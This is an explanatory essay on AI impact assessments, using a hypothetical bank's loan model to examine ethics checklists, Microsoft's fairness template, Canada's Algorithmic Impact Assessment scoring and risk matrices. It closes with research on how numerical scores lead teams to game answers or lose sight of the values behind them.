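Sociologists call this sort of planning, coordinating and persuading "articulation work". Madaio and colleagues found that employers undervalue it and rarely recognise it as part of responsible AI. Participants mostly expected product or project managers to do it, though these managers might need help from data scientists and outside experts to judge which items applied. It was even less clear who should decide whether an item was complete. Several people wanted an expert to approve the answers, but most said their teams had nobody qualified.

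Some participants thought that adapting a checklist was itself valuable. One team spent part of its half-day kickoff meeting on an ethics checklist and discussed whether its model should include race and gender. When the question came up again months later, people could refer to the reasons they had agreed on. Another participant said that after a few rounds, the awareness people had gained mattered more than the completed template. If so, a company that pays a consultant to tailor its checklist may lose much of the benefit.

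However, the team that held the kickoff meeting chose to do so. The participant from that team pointed out that the checklist is designed for people who engage in good faith. Because teams are free to customise the checklist, a team that wants to avoid the work can delete the awkward items.

### The fairness questions in Microsoft's template

Microsoft's (2022) template gives teams less freedom. Its fairness section has three goals, and the team answers separately for each intended use of the system. The bank's team might fill it in as follows.

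**Quality of service** covers cases where the system works better for some demographic groups than for others and building it differently could fix this. The team names the affected stakeholders in the first column, here loan applicants. It lists the demographic groups it is prioritising in the second, such as recent immigrants, and explains how each group might be affected in the third. For example, the model has little credit history for recent immigrants, so its predictions about them may be less accurate.

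**Allocation of resources and opportunities** has the same three columns. It applies to any system whose outputs directly affect access to finance, jobs, housing and several other things, so the team can't plausibly skip it. The third column might now list more wrongful refusals as a consequence of less accurate predictions.

The **stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs** category applies when a system describes or depicts people. The loan model produces only a score, so the team enters "N/A" in the first column. If the bank later adds a chatbot that explains refusals, the team will need to change this answer.

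The word "prioritizing" in the second column is useful because it makes the team choose. But the team doesn't have to record which groups it considered but didn't prioritize, so a reader can't tell whether it left out older applicants for a good reason or never thought of them.

Near the end of the template, the team copies the harms it has found into a table and adds its first ideas for mitigations. It then marks each of three fairness goals "Yes" or "No" and must explain any "No" in a single box shared by all three. A team can avoid the further development requirements that follow a "Yes" by writing a sentence or two, so a reviewer should read the "No" answers first.

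An example in Microsoft's guide (2022) shows how easily a team can dismiss a harm too early. An imaginary system predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital, so that staff can allocate beds. The guide states that the quality-of-service harm does not apply to this system and gives no reason. In discussing allocation, however, it explains that patients from low-income backgrounds may have a history of short stays for financial reasons, so the system may predict stays that are too short for them. Predictions that are less accurate for poorer patients look very much like a difference in quality of service. A team can only rule out such differences by checking for them, but the option to enter "N/A" comes before any check.

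The fairness part has no field for test results. Under Microsoft's internal standard, teams are to complete the assessment early, typically while they are still defining the product, so there may be nothing to test yet. The answers are predictions, and somebody has to return to them once the model exists. Microsoft requires a review at least once a year and before each new release stage. The sign-off page also has a column, close to a yes/no item, in which reviewers confirm that people with different expertise worked on the document together.

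### Tests of a template and a card

Few organisations have published evaluations of their templates. Bogucka and colleagues at Nokia Bell Labs evaluated a template they had based on the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. They worked through five versions with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts at a large technology company, after two other experts had helped with the first draft.

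The regulations refer to risks to individuals, groups, organisations and society, but practitioners struggled to think of realistic risks under those headings. One compliance expert said that teams found them too complicated and too remote from how they thought about their business. The researchers regrouped the risks by source: the technology itself, people's interactions with it, and its wider effects on society. Practitioners found this grouping easier to approach.

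The final report has five sections, on the system's use, risks, mitigations, benefits and governance. The researchers wrote 32 plain statements for teams to respond to instead of starting from a blank page. Nineteen are about the system's components and data and only three are about risks and mitigations, so a team could spend most of its time on the parts that engineers already know best.

For the evaluation, a researcher and a designer responded to the 32 statements about an app that monitors employees' behaviour in meetings, and the authors turned their responses into a report. According to the report, the app could fall into a lower risk category if it only summarised meetings and stopped monitoring individuals. An assessment ought to produce design alternatives like this. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts then compared the report with a more generic one. They rated the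 new template at around 4 out of 5 on each of its four design requirements, and judged it more complete and broader than the generic version. But these 13 people read a finished report, so their ratings can't show whether the questions make a team think.

A later experiment was much larger, but it also studied readers. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) condensed the report into a card with short, labelled boxes for benefits, risks, mitigations and data. The study recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. Each participant wrote one email arguing for or against a supermarket's use of an AI system after reading a card, and another about a different system after reading a full report.

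Two of the authors graded the emails without knowing which document the writer had used. Emails based on the card averaged 3.3 out of 5, against 2.1 for the report. Participants also finished faster with the card. Compliance experts, for instance, took about seven and a half minutes rather than ten. Most people in every group preferred the card, though some found it too simple for a complex decision.

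The difference in quality is large, but the grading probably favoured the card, because graders rewarded emails that covered risks, mitigations and similar points, and the card has a labelled box for each. The result still supports the idea that people write about whatever a document shows them. A bank could attach a card like this to each assessment for its release committee, as long as the team has already done the longer analysis.

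### What a form leaves out

If people write about what is on the form, whoever designs it partly decides which harms they will discuss. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues go further and argue that an assessment partly creates the "impacts" it measures.

They distinguish impacts from harms. A harm is something that happens to people in their own circumstances. An impact is a measure that stands in for harms, so that experts, companies and regulators can discuss them in the same terms. For example, an environmental assessment might estimate how much a factory would raise the level of a pollutant in a river. The harms could be that children fall ill, crops become inedible and people can no longer enjoy the water. The assessment measures only the pollutant, so the harms have to be inferred. That might require a chemist who knows how a toxin moves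 through groundwater, a clinician who knows what it does to the body, and a psychologist who has studied how exposed children learn.

Metcalf and colleagues treat impacts as real. The pollutant is in the river, but people chose to measure it and chose what to compare it with, since an impact is usually a difference from what would have happened otherwise.

The same choices arise at the bank. Suppose the form records that the model wrongly refuses 11% of recent immigrants. This looks like a harm compared with 4% for other borrowers, but like an improvement if the bank's loan officers used to wrongly refuse 15% of recent immigrants. Neither comparison covers refused applicants who turn to a much more expensive lender, or people whom the model approves for loans they can't afford. If the form has no place for such outcomes, nobody has to explain or prevent them, and a reader of the assessment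 may conclude that they don't exist.

The bank can't follow each rejected applicant for years, so its assessment has to measure stand-ins for harm. Metcalf and colleagues accept that stand-ins are convenient, but want people to keep checking how close they are to the actual harms, and think affected communities and several kinds of expert should help choose them. The bank could do some of this with little effort. It could ask a debt adviser what usually happens to people after a refusal, and add a question to the form: "What could happen to these people that none of our figures would show?"

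### Standard or tailored questions

With standard questions, the bank can compare its two hundred projects and see, for example, that twelve teams have never tested their models on recent immigrants. Reviewers know where to look, and a team can't quietly leave out a difficult subject. The bank also needs comparable answers if it wants to score them.

Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab (2024), in *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI*, argue that without agreed norms, developers may put their own interests ahead of a useful assessment, and that a template for the process could limit their discretion. The field has little agreement. The paper cites a 2023 review by Stahl and colleagues of 38 ways to assess the impact of AI, which differ in the issues they address and how they address them. Some involve detailed data analysis, while others put more weight on consulting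 the people affected. Some emphasise publishing the results, and others are mainly for internal compliance.

But Skoric and colleagues also accept that no single assessment will suit every system. A question that covers both a loan model and a chatbot has to be fairly general, so the answers will be general too. Time is also a constraint. In a 2023 comparison of frameworks in the journal *AI and Society*, one checklist took about an hour and a half. For two hundred projects, that would be 300 hours if one person filled in each checklist, or 1,500 if five people discussed it. A bank could spare that much time, but not if half of the questions are irrelevant.

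Tailoring can cause problems later, when other people reuse the result. The 2024 study by Madaio and colleagues describes a team that adapted a documentation template for one dataset, then used the adapted version for another that seemed similar. The team had left out sections that turned out to be crucial for the second dataset.

A sensible compromise is to keep a few questions identical for every project and let teams write the rest. At the bank, the fixed questions could be the three-part fairness item and the one about consequences that the figures would not show. The loan team might add a question about applicants without a credit history, and the chatbot team one about customers who write in their second language. If a team deletes a standard question, the form should still show the question, the reason for deleting it, and the name of someone outside the team who agreed. Each new project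 should start from the full form, because the last team's shortened copy reflects judgements about a different system.

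## Turning answers into a score

If all the bank's teams answer some of the same questions, the bank can score the answers and use the total to decide which projects get a quick look and which go to a committee. Canada's federal government publishes how it scores its own questionnaire, so anyone can calculate the result of any set of answers.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

A federal department must complete the assessment before it uses an automated system to make or support an administrative decision about a client, such as whether to grant a benefit or a visa. The rule took effect in April 2019. Systems already in use had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a framework that adapts US guidance on AI risk to Canadian rules.

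The official guide, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, was last updated on 28 May 2026. It lists 65 risk questions in six areas, worth up to 169 points:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 | 31% |
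| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

The tool adds up the points to get a raw impact score, then converts it to a percentage of 169. A project that scores up to 25% is in Level I (little to no impact). Level II (moderate impact) covers 26% to 50%, Level III (high impact) 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high impact) anything above 75%. Another 41 questions cover mitigations and are worth up to 77 points, with 10 for consulting people and 67 for safeguards such as audit trails and a way for clients to challenge a decision.

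The weights are judgements. For *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, Kaye (2024) interviewed two of the officials who look after the tool. Their team sets the points for each question by considering how significant it is relative to the others. These judgements have changed. In an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide, consultations accounted for 2 of 46 mitigation points, or 4%, and they now account for 13%.

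A project's level determines what the department has to do. At Level II and above, an outside expert must review the project, and the department must publish the review or a summary before the system goes into production. Level IV requires at least two experts, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025). Bitar, Hall and Deshaies describe some other duties in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*. From Level II, the department must tell the public that it is automating the process. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and the department needs a contingency plan in case the system becomes unavailable.

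### How one point can change the level

A department with enough mitigations gets a discount. If it has at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from its raw score. Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, the department needs 62 points. (In October 2025 the maximum was 75, and 60 points were enough.)

Suppose a system has a raw score of 95, which is 56% of 169 and puts it in Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but with 62 its score falls to 80.75, or 48%. That is Level II, where a person may no longer have to make the final decision. In an older version of the questionnaire, a department could earn that one point by keeping a log of the occasions when staff overruled the system.

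The deduction changes the level only for raw scores that are not far above a threshold:

| Level without the deduction | Raw scores that drop a level | Level with the deduction |
|---|---|---|
| II | 44 to 50 | I |
| III | 86 to 100 | II |
| IV | 128 to 150 | III |

These figures assume that the tool rounds to the nearest whole percentage. A different rounding rule would move each boundary by about a point.

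This scoring rule has some odd effects. A department needs 62 mitigation points to qualify for the deduction, so one that goes from 20 to 61 has probably made its system much safer, yet its score doesn't change. The deduction is a percentage of the raw score, so it is larger for riskier systems. A raw score of 50 falls by 7.5 points, and a raw score of 150 falls by 22.5. A department that consulted nobody could also still qualify, because the other safeguards are worth 67 points.

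In the tool's defence, a department can't reach the 80% standard with a few token measures. It also has to complete a new assessment with updated information to lower its level, as carrying out the duties that come with its level isn't enough.

### When the team doesn't know the answer

Departments should answer every question. If they don't know an answer, the guide tells them to choose the option with the lowest score.

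On a risk question, the lowest score means the least risk. Suppose that 12 of the 95 points in the example came from three questions about the data, and that the team had never looked into any of them. If those questions got the lowest score instead, and that score was zero, the raw score would fall to 83, or 49%, and the system would be in Level II, even though it is just as risky as before and the team knows less about it.

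On a mitigation question, the lowest score means no credit, so not knowing the answer can hurt the team. A team with 64 points that isn't sure about a three-point safeguard would fall to 61, below the 62 needed for the deduction. But for most teams already below 62, losing a few more points makes no difference. Overall, a team is more likely to gain than lose from not knowing.

A plausible reason for the rule is that departments first complete the assessment at the start of the design phase, when they can't know many of the answers. If each unknown counted as the worst case, nearly every new project would look dangerous. Departments must complete the assessment again before the system goes into production, when they should know more. An outside reviewer is also supposed to start by checking the answers and confirming the level, but Level I projects don't need a reviewer. If a system is placed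 in Level I because the team didn't know the answers, it also avoids the review most likely to uncover the mistake.

Newer versions deal with part of the problem. *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes "Unsure" as an answer to whether the training data represents the clients and whether biases in it could lead to discrimination. A team that chooses "Unsure" has to explain why. The document doesn't give the points for each answer, so it is unclear whether "Unsure" counts as a risk.

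### Reading a published assessment

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model for Employment Insurance, the federal benefit for people who lose their jobs. When new information about a claim arrives, an officer may need to recalculate the benefit. There have been about 300,000 such recalculations a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model predicts whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the cases with no expected change, so officers can concentrate on the rest.

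The project had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The department used version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, which had around 80 questions and took at least 35 minutes, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. The maximum raw score in that older version was 126 rather than 169, so 30 points came to 24%, which put the project in Level I, three points short of Level II. The mitigation score was 63% of the maximum, too low for the deduction. At Level I the department didn't need a peer review, a public notice or special approval, and the system could make decisions without direct human involvement.

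Most of the score has little to do with what could happen to claimants. Data questions account for 18 of the 30 points, including four for using personal information and four for drawing on several sources. The department rated the effects on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment as "little to no impact" and received one point for each.

The economic rating is the hardest to accept. The department justified it by saying the model was 90% accurate in spotting claims where the benefit stays the same. It described the worst case as a claimant who is entitled to a higher benefit but whose claim the model marks as unchanged. That person could never receive the money they are owed. Staff check a random sample of these claims, and an officer will recalculate if the claimant gets in touch, but people who don't know they are owed money have little reason to call.

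The 90% is also ambiguous. It could mean that the model recognises nine out of ten unchanged claims and sends the tenth to an officer, which wastes some time but hurts nobody. Or it could mean that one in ten of the claims it marks as unchanged should have changed. The second would be much more serious, but the score would be the same.

The written answers don't help much. The department answered six questions with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog, including one about why the effects on people's rights would be small. It also received four risk points for saying that the system connects to other IT systems, and one mitigation point for saying that it connects to none. The score of 30 is therefore not good evidence that the model is harmful or that it is harmless. With random checks and human follow-up, the model may well be better for claimants than a backlog of a million cases.

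Some of these answers would be harder to give under the 2025 questions. One question covers the impact of wrongly including or overlooking someone, which is the department's worst case. The questions on rights and economic interests now cover the impacts a decision "could" have, whereas the older version covered what the impacts "will likely be".

Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in a system with higher stakes, which sorts applications for Canadian visitor visas and automatically approves some applicants' eligibility. In *Is This Not Enough?*, they compared the published assessment with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The system was in Level II overall, but the immigration department rated its impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because officers still make every refusal. Only nine of the 65 risk questions called for a long explanation.

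Applicants worried a lot about delays and about not knowing what the department wanted. Das and colleagues argue that the assessment doesn't adequately cover the harm that waiting can do. Reddit users aren't a representative sample, and only about 5% of the posts were specifically about visitor visas, so the study can't show how common these problems are. But it suggests a kind of harm that a department could miss if it considers only wrongful refusals.

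### How a total can hide a serious harm

A total lets a good result in one area make up for a bad one in another, which specialists in decision-making call compensation. Suppose the bank scores its models from 0 to 10 on four criteria, with higher scores being better, and releases any model with at least 24 points:

| | Privacy | Security | Explanations | Fairness | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
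| Model A | 9 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 27 | Released |
| Model B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 23 | Held back |

Model A might wrongly refuse recent immigrants at three times the rate of everyone else, but the bank releases it because storing their data securely raises its total score. A committee that sees only the totals wouldn't know about the difference in wrongful refusals.

Canada's tool can do the same thing. If a department gave the worst possible answer to all 20 impact questions, the system would score 52 points, or 31%, from those answers alone. That would put it in Level II, "moderate impact", and it would need about 34 more points from other areas to reach Level III. Such a system would probably get many of those points, for example by using sensitive personal data. Still, it seems wrong for the level of a system that could ruin lives to depend on how many databases it uses.

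Compensation can also happen inside a single answer. The Canadian questionnaire has one rating for a decision's combined impact on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. A system might protect privacy well but treat people in a degrading way, and the team has to weigh these effects against each other to choose a single rating.

Changing the weights can change which project ranks first, but it doesn't remove compensation. *CORTEX* (2025) proposes a risk score for AI systems that combines a measure of likelihood and impact with five other factors. Every factor runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. Organisations can use the default weights or set their own, for instance by expert judgement.

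A small change in the weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose the bank scores risk on two factors. The loan model gets 0.9 for harm to customers and 0.4 for sensitive data, while a chatbot gets 0.3 and 0.9. With equal weights, the loan model is riskier, at 0.65 against 0.60. If the bank gives harm a weight of 40% and data 60%, the chatbot becomes riskier, at 0.66 against 0.60. Few people could say with confidence that 50% is the right weight for harm and 40% is wrong. So before relying on a ranking, the bank should vary the weights a little and check whether the order changes.

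### Why multiplying ratings doesn't work

Many organisations assess risks with a matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. The cells are coloured, usually from green to red. A team can easily turn the matrix into a score by rating likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two ratings.

However, these ratings are ordinal; they put things in order without showing how far apart they are. A harm with a severity of 4 is worse than one with a severity of 2, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad.

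The result depends on which numbers the designer chose for the levels. Suppose the bank gives wrongful refusals a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 4, for a score of 12, and a leak of applicants' data a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 5, for a score of 10. Wrongful refusals rank as the greater risk. But the five severity levels could just as well have been numbered 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, which keeps them in the same order. Wrongful refusals would then score 15 and the leak 20, reversing the ranking even though the bank has learned nothing new about either risk.

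Engineers and doctors often score a risk by multiplying ratings of its severity, how often the failure occurs, and how hard it is to detect. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), about safety checks in a form of radiotherapy, uses this method but warns that statements such as "twice the risk" have no formal validity and that averaging several raters' scores isn't justified. It also notes that many combinations of ratings produce the same number, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a more important risk.

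At least one AI developer has used a similar formula. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to get a score between 1 and 64. If each factor runs from 1 to 4, which would fit that range, six different combinations give a score of 16. A frequent, severe hazard that is easy to notice would get the same score as a rare, severe one that is very hard to notice, although the first might need a better design and the second better monitoring. The evaluation scored the company 0% on how precisely it defined its method, because it was unclear how the company arrived at the individual ratings.

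Even with real probabilities and costs, a matrix that sorts them into broad bands can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating, as the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008. Suppose a matrix counts a probability above 50% as high and a loss above €50,000 as high, and colours a risk red if both are high and amber if only one is. A 45% chance of losing €1 million (an expected loss of €450,000) would be amber, while a 55% chance of losing €60,000 (an expected loss of €33,000) would be red. Cox also found that when the more severe risks are the rarer ones, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than picking at random.

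Risk matrices can be used more carefully. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), which uses Sydney rainfall as an example, sets out a consistent way to choose warning levels from a matrix and check them against what happened. The method penalises missed events more than false alarms, on average, and does not multiply certainty by severity. A bank could borrow part of this idea by writing "at least a 10% chance" instead of "likely", and comparing its forecasts with its complaints data a year later. That works for common problems such as wrongful refusals, but the bank would need a very long time to check its estimate for a disaster it expects once in fifty years.

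### What scores are good for

Despite these problems, scores have the advantage of recording how harms were weighed. A bank with two hundred projects has to put them in some order, and a person who does it without a score will still weigh harms against each other but won't have written down how. People can criticise Canada's treatment of unknown answers because the government published the rule. It would be much harder to catch an official who quietly gave uncertain projects the benefit of the doubt.

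Scores also make triage more consistent, since the same answers always lead to the same level. The answers can still vary, because one team may call an impact moderate that another would call high. Teams can also use a score to see in advance what they will have to do. A department with a minor system doesn't have to find outside experts, but one with a Level IV system must, even if it objects. Etalab (2021), the French government's open-data office, noted that most of the assessment tools it examined, with the exception of Canada's, gave little detail about the consequences of a result.

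Even a crude matrix has advantages. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a paper on electric aircraft safety, notes that colour-coded matrices are simple to understand and cites earlier findings that they promote discussion. It also warns that ranking risks by single numbers can be misleading.

The case for using scores for public comparison is weaker so far. Canada's Open Government Portal publishes assessments as documents and machine-readable files, so a researcher could compare different departments' answers. But Kaye counted only 22 published assessments in 2024, and nearly half came from the immigration department. By comparison, Das and Ahmed (2026) analysed 409 systems in the federal AI register of November 2025, though many probably don't make decisions about clients and wouldn't need an assessment. Changes to the questionnaire also make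 scores harder to compare, since a score of 30 was 24% in the older version and would be 18% now.

The heaviest users of the published assessments seem to care more about the details than the scores. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, was surprised to find that the immigration department had published an analysis of how one of its tools affected different groups. Lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool sorted applicants, which they couldn't have learned from the total score.

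### Alternatives to a single total

The simplest fix for compensation is a minimum score for each criterion. If the bank required at least 4 out of 10 on everything, Model A would fail on fairness however well it protected data. Etalab asked whether an assessment should include something similar, a "note éliminatoire", which is a mark low enough to disqualify a system. Canada could do this without changing much else by putting any system with a "very high" impact on rights in at least Level III, whatever its total.

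A minimum has its own drawbacks. Somebody has to choose it, and a model with a 4 will pass while an almost identical one with a 3 fails. Teams may also stop improving a model once it reaches the minimum. If the bank sets minimums for thirty criteria, almost every project will fail at least one, and managers will grant exceptions. It makes more sense to set a few minimums, for harms the bank would not accept in exchange for anything else.

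Another option is a profile, which shows the rating for each criterion without adding them up. The European Commission's method for research projects works this way. A profile of Model A would show three good ratings and one terrible one, which would be difficult to overlook. But a profile often can't rank projects. Model A is better than Model B on three criteria and worse on one, so somebody has to decide what matters more. That is probably good for a release decision, because the committee ought to have that argument, but it is too slow for sorting two hundred projects.

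A team that doesn't know some of the answers can give its score as a range. It calculates the score twice, once with the lowest option for every unknown answer and once with the highest. Suppose a department's known answers come to 78 points under Canada's rules, and three unanswered questions are worth up to four points each. The score is then between 78 and 90, or 46% to 53%, so the system could be in Level II or Level III. Under the current instruction to choose the lowest option, it would be in Level II.

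The department could treat the system as Level III until it has found the missing answers, which gives the team a reason to look for them. If both ends of the range fall in the same level, the missing answers can't affect the department's duties, and the team can investigate them when it has time. However, the range covers only the answers the team knows it is missing, so it will be too narrow if the team is confident in an answer that is wrong.

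These methods work well together. The bank could use a total with ranges to decide which projects to examine first, and move any project with a very serious rating to the front of the queue regardless of its total. The release committee should get each project's profile, with the unknown answers marked. It doesn't need the total, which is only for setting the order of review.

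## How scores change the way a team reasons

People often answer differently when someone turns their answers into points, which makes the bank's scoring rules harder to design. In a 2007 article on American law school rankings, the sociologists Espeland and Sauder used the term reactivity for the changes people make because somebody is measuring or evaluating them. For example, a law school that knows how a magazine ranks it starts to run itself differently.

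They traced this to two mechanisms. One is commensuration, the expression of different qualities on a single scale. It lets a law school compare its admissions office with its careers office by how much each adds to the school's rank. The other is the self-fulfilling prophecy. When a school slips a few places, partly by chance, some strong applicants go elsewhere, and the next year's students do have lower test scores. Something similar could happen at the bank. If a low score exempts a model from review, nobody looks for its faults, and a year later its clean record seems to confirm the score.

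Law school rankings are public, and a school can rise only if another falls, whereas perhaps a dozen people will ever see the loan model's score. But law schools have dealt with rankings since 1990, much longer than any AI team has used an ethics score, so they are useful for studying long-term effects.

A score might draw a team's attention to the items that earn points, or lead people to choose answers for their effect on the total. People might also start to treat the number as a reason in itself. Scoring can also help, because colleagues who have each written down a rating can see whether they disagree.

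### Attention moves to what earns points

A team with two hours to fill in a form will probably spend them on the answers that earn points. If a bank awards points for comparing error rates but none for asking a debt adviser what happens to people after a refusal, the team will compare error rates first and may never call the adviser. The team may be sincere and take the points as a guide to what the bank cares about.

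Espeland (2016), in *Reverse Engineering and Emotional Attachments as Mechanisms Mediating the Effects of Quantification*, describes how rankings affected law school admissions. *U.S. News & World Report* based 40% of a school's score on reputation, 25% on selectivity, 20% on graduates' jobs and exam results, and 15% on resources such as library books. It did not measure teaching quality. Schools offered scholarships to applicants with high test scores and set aside the question of whether these were the best students to admit.

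Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, saw a related effect among 38 students on a course about AI and society. In one 80-minute class, teams of three or four filled in an impact assessment for an imaginary, highly realistic video chatbot. Half the teams assessed a general-purpose version, and the other half assessed one that conducted first-round job interviews. Each team used Canada's form, Microsoft's, or one from the US government's council of chief information officers. Before and after the exercise, each student listed the three issues they thought most needed attention.

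Afterwards, five students who had used Microsoft's form listed stereotyping, and nobody who had used another form did. Several who had used the US form, the only one with a question about people under 18, worried about children. But only the Canadian form produced a score, so these students were responding to the questions and not to a score. A score might strengthen the effect, but this result can't show that it does.

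*Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) examined the effect of numbers more directly. A fairness toolkit is software that calculates fairness metrics for a model and offers ways to improve them. The researchers gave 30 machine learning practitioners a dataset and asked them to investigate whether a hospital could predict which patients would return within 30 days. The ten participants who had no practical experience with fairness methods did this task without a toolkit, took a short tutorial on one, and then did a similar task for an insurance company.

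These ten participants did not naturally think about fairness on the first task. After the tutorial, they discussed unfair predictions and trade-offs between fairness and accuracy, though sometimes superficially. More than half of the experienced participants had concerns about the toolkits, including that users might stop thinking about anything the metrics left out. However, the researchers found no sign that the toolkits changed how participants thought about wider questions of harm, such as whether to build the model at all.

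There is some evidence that measuring something gets an AI team to talk about it. The evidence that measurement also keeps people from discussing other subjects has so far come mainly from outside AI, such as from research on law school rankings. Balayn and colleagues observed each person for only an hour or two, which may be too short for a habit to form.

### Answers chosen for their effect on the total

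Law school administrators told Espeland and Sauder that they reverse engineered their rank by breaking the total into its components and looking for the ones that were easiest to change. For instance, second-year transfers' grades and test scores didn't count, so a school could turn down first-year applicants with weaker scores and take more transfers the following year. Schools also counted any job, however menial, as a successful placement, and some hired their own unemployed graduates until it was time to report the figures.

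An AI team could do the same with an ethics score. Suppose the loan model is just over the threshold for committee review. The form takes off two points if applicants can appeal, so the team adds an appeals process and avoids the committee. The score has improved the product if refused applicants can now reach someone who can overturn the decision. But the team could also get the two points off by counting the general complaints address at the bottom of every letter as an appeals process, which would change nothing for applicants.

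The classroom study hints that scores can lead teams to bend their answers. The Canadian form showed students its scores as they answered. One student, whose team couldn't work out how the points related to their answers, wanted to go back through a finished draft and "see what alternative choices would result in a lower score". The student may have wanted a safer design or just a better number, and the procedure would have been the same for either. Another student noticed that many of the form's questions on mitigations were about whether a procedure existed, and that an in-house procedure of any quality would do. Nobody in the class had anything to gain from a low score, though, so the study can't show how often teams with a launch date would bend their answers.

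Espeland expects more gaming when a measure has serious consequences, when it is public, when it is far removed from what it stands for, and when what it stands for is very hard to achieve. She expects less when people regard the measure as legitimate, have enough time to make real changes, and get credit for their efforts as well as for results. The bank's form would be private, which helps. But a high score could delay a launch, and making a loan model fair is much harder than raising its fairness rating, so the bank should expect some gaming.

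One way to make gaming harder is to keep the weights secret, as *U.S. News* did with some components of its employment measure after years of disclosing more and more about its methods. But secrecy would also stop an honest team from seeing which design change would reduce the risk most, and outsiders could no longer criticise the weights as they can in Canada. The bank would do better to publish the weights and require a team to give a reason whenever it changes an answer after seeing its total. The reviewer can then check whether the design changed along with the answer.

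### The number replaces the reasons behind it

"Value Capture" (2024), an article by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes what happens when people with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers simplified versions of them, usually as numbers, and begin to reason from the simplified versions instead. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker to get healthier and ends up caring about the daily step count, even on days when a swim would do them more good. This differs from gaming an ethics form, because a product manager who games the form hasn't lost sight of the honest answer.

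Simplified values are attractive partly because they are clear and easy to justify to other people. The bank's data scientist may have joined the project wanting the model to treat people decently, but that is hard to define, and a fairness rating of 8 out of 10 is easier to demonstrate in a meeting. After a year of reporting the rating, the data scientist may come to think of fairness as whatever raises it. This is harder for a reviewer to catch than gaming, because nobody has written anything they believe to be false. Nguyen supports his philosophical argument with examples, so it explains how value capture could happen but doesn't show how common it is.

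The closest evidence from AI practitioners again comes from Balayn and colleagues. Of their 30 participants, 12 used the toolkits uncritically. They applied all the available fairness metrics without considering what the metrics meant or whether they suited the task, and accepted a model once certain metrics, often picked arbitrarily, reached certain values. One of the more critical participants said that "Fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox".

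The choice of metric matters because a model can look perfectly fair on one metric and unfair on another. Suppose the bank tests its loan model on 1,000 past borrowers who were recent immigrants and 1,000 who were not:

| | Recent immigrants | Other borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid their loan | 800 | 750 |
| Repaid, but the model would refuse them | 88 (11%) | 30 (4%) |
| Did not repay, but the model would approve them | 28 | 20 |
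| Total the model would approve | 740 (74%) | 740 (74%) |

A team that compares approval rates will find no difference between immigrants and other applicants, even though, among people who repaid, the model wrongly refuses immigrants almost three times as often. The approval rates match only because immigrants in this sample were more likely to repay and the model did not account for this. A team that calculates ten metrics and reports the most favorable one may never discover the disparity in wrongful refusals.

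In a review co-authored by Agathe Balayn, Deng and colleagues summarise the 2023 study more strongly, saying that many practitioners attempted to "falsely justify" a model's fairness with the metrics they had picked. The original paper describes people who didn't reflect on what they were doing, which needs a different remedy from dishonesty. Training might help someone who doesn't understand a metric, but it could make a dishonest colleague better at choosing metrics that make a model look fair.

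Inexperience probably explains part of the result. Six of the ten participants who were new to fairness took the toolkits at face value, compared with four of the nine who had some experience and two of the eleven who had a lot. All ten participants who had spent time discussing fairness with researchers or colleagues from other disciplines chose their metrics to suit the task. The groups are small, and people who already thought critically may have been more likely to seek out such discussions. One newcomer said the conversation with the interviewer had changed their view more than the toolkit had.

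An experiment in schools suggests, though only by analogy, that adding written comments to a number may not be enough to keep people thinking about the reasons. In 1988 the psychologist Ruth Butler gave 132 Israeli schoolchildren, all high or low achievers, a series of short tasks and gave each child a written comment on their work, a numerical grade, or both. Children who received only comments generally stayed more interested and performed better on later tasks, while those who received both did about as badly as those who received only a grade. A likely explanation is that a grade makes children compare themselves with others, and a comment can't undo that. A 2021 meta-analysis by Koenka and colleagues also found that comments led to better work and motivation than grades did, although students with grades achieved more than students with no feedback.

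Adults assessing a loan model are in a different position from children whose own ability is being graded. The comparison with them fits best when a reviewer returns the form with a risk level at the top and three paragraphs of criticism underneath. A team that sees it has the lowest risk level may not read the criticism. The bank could easily test this by sending half its teams the comments first and the level a few days later, after they have replied.

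### A shared rating brings disagreement into the open

Five people in a meeting can agree that a model has "some fairness risks" and each mean something different. If each has already rated the risks "low", "medium" or "high", the differences are visible and somebody will probably ask about them.
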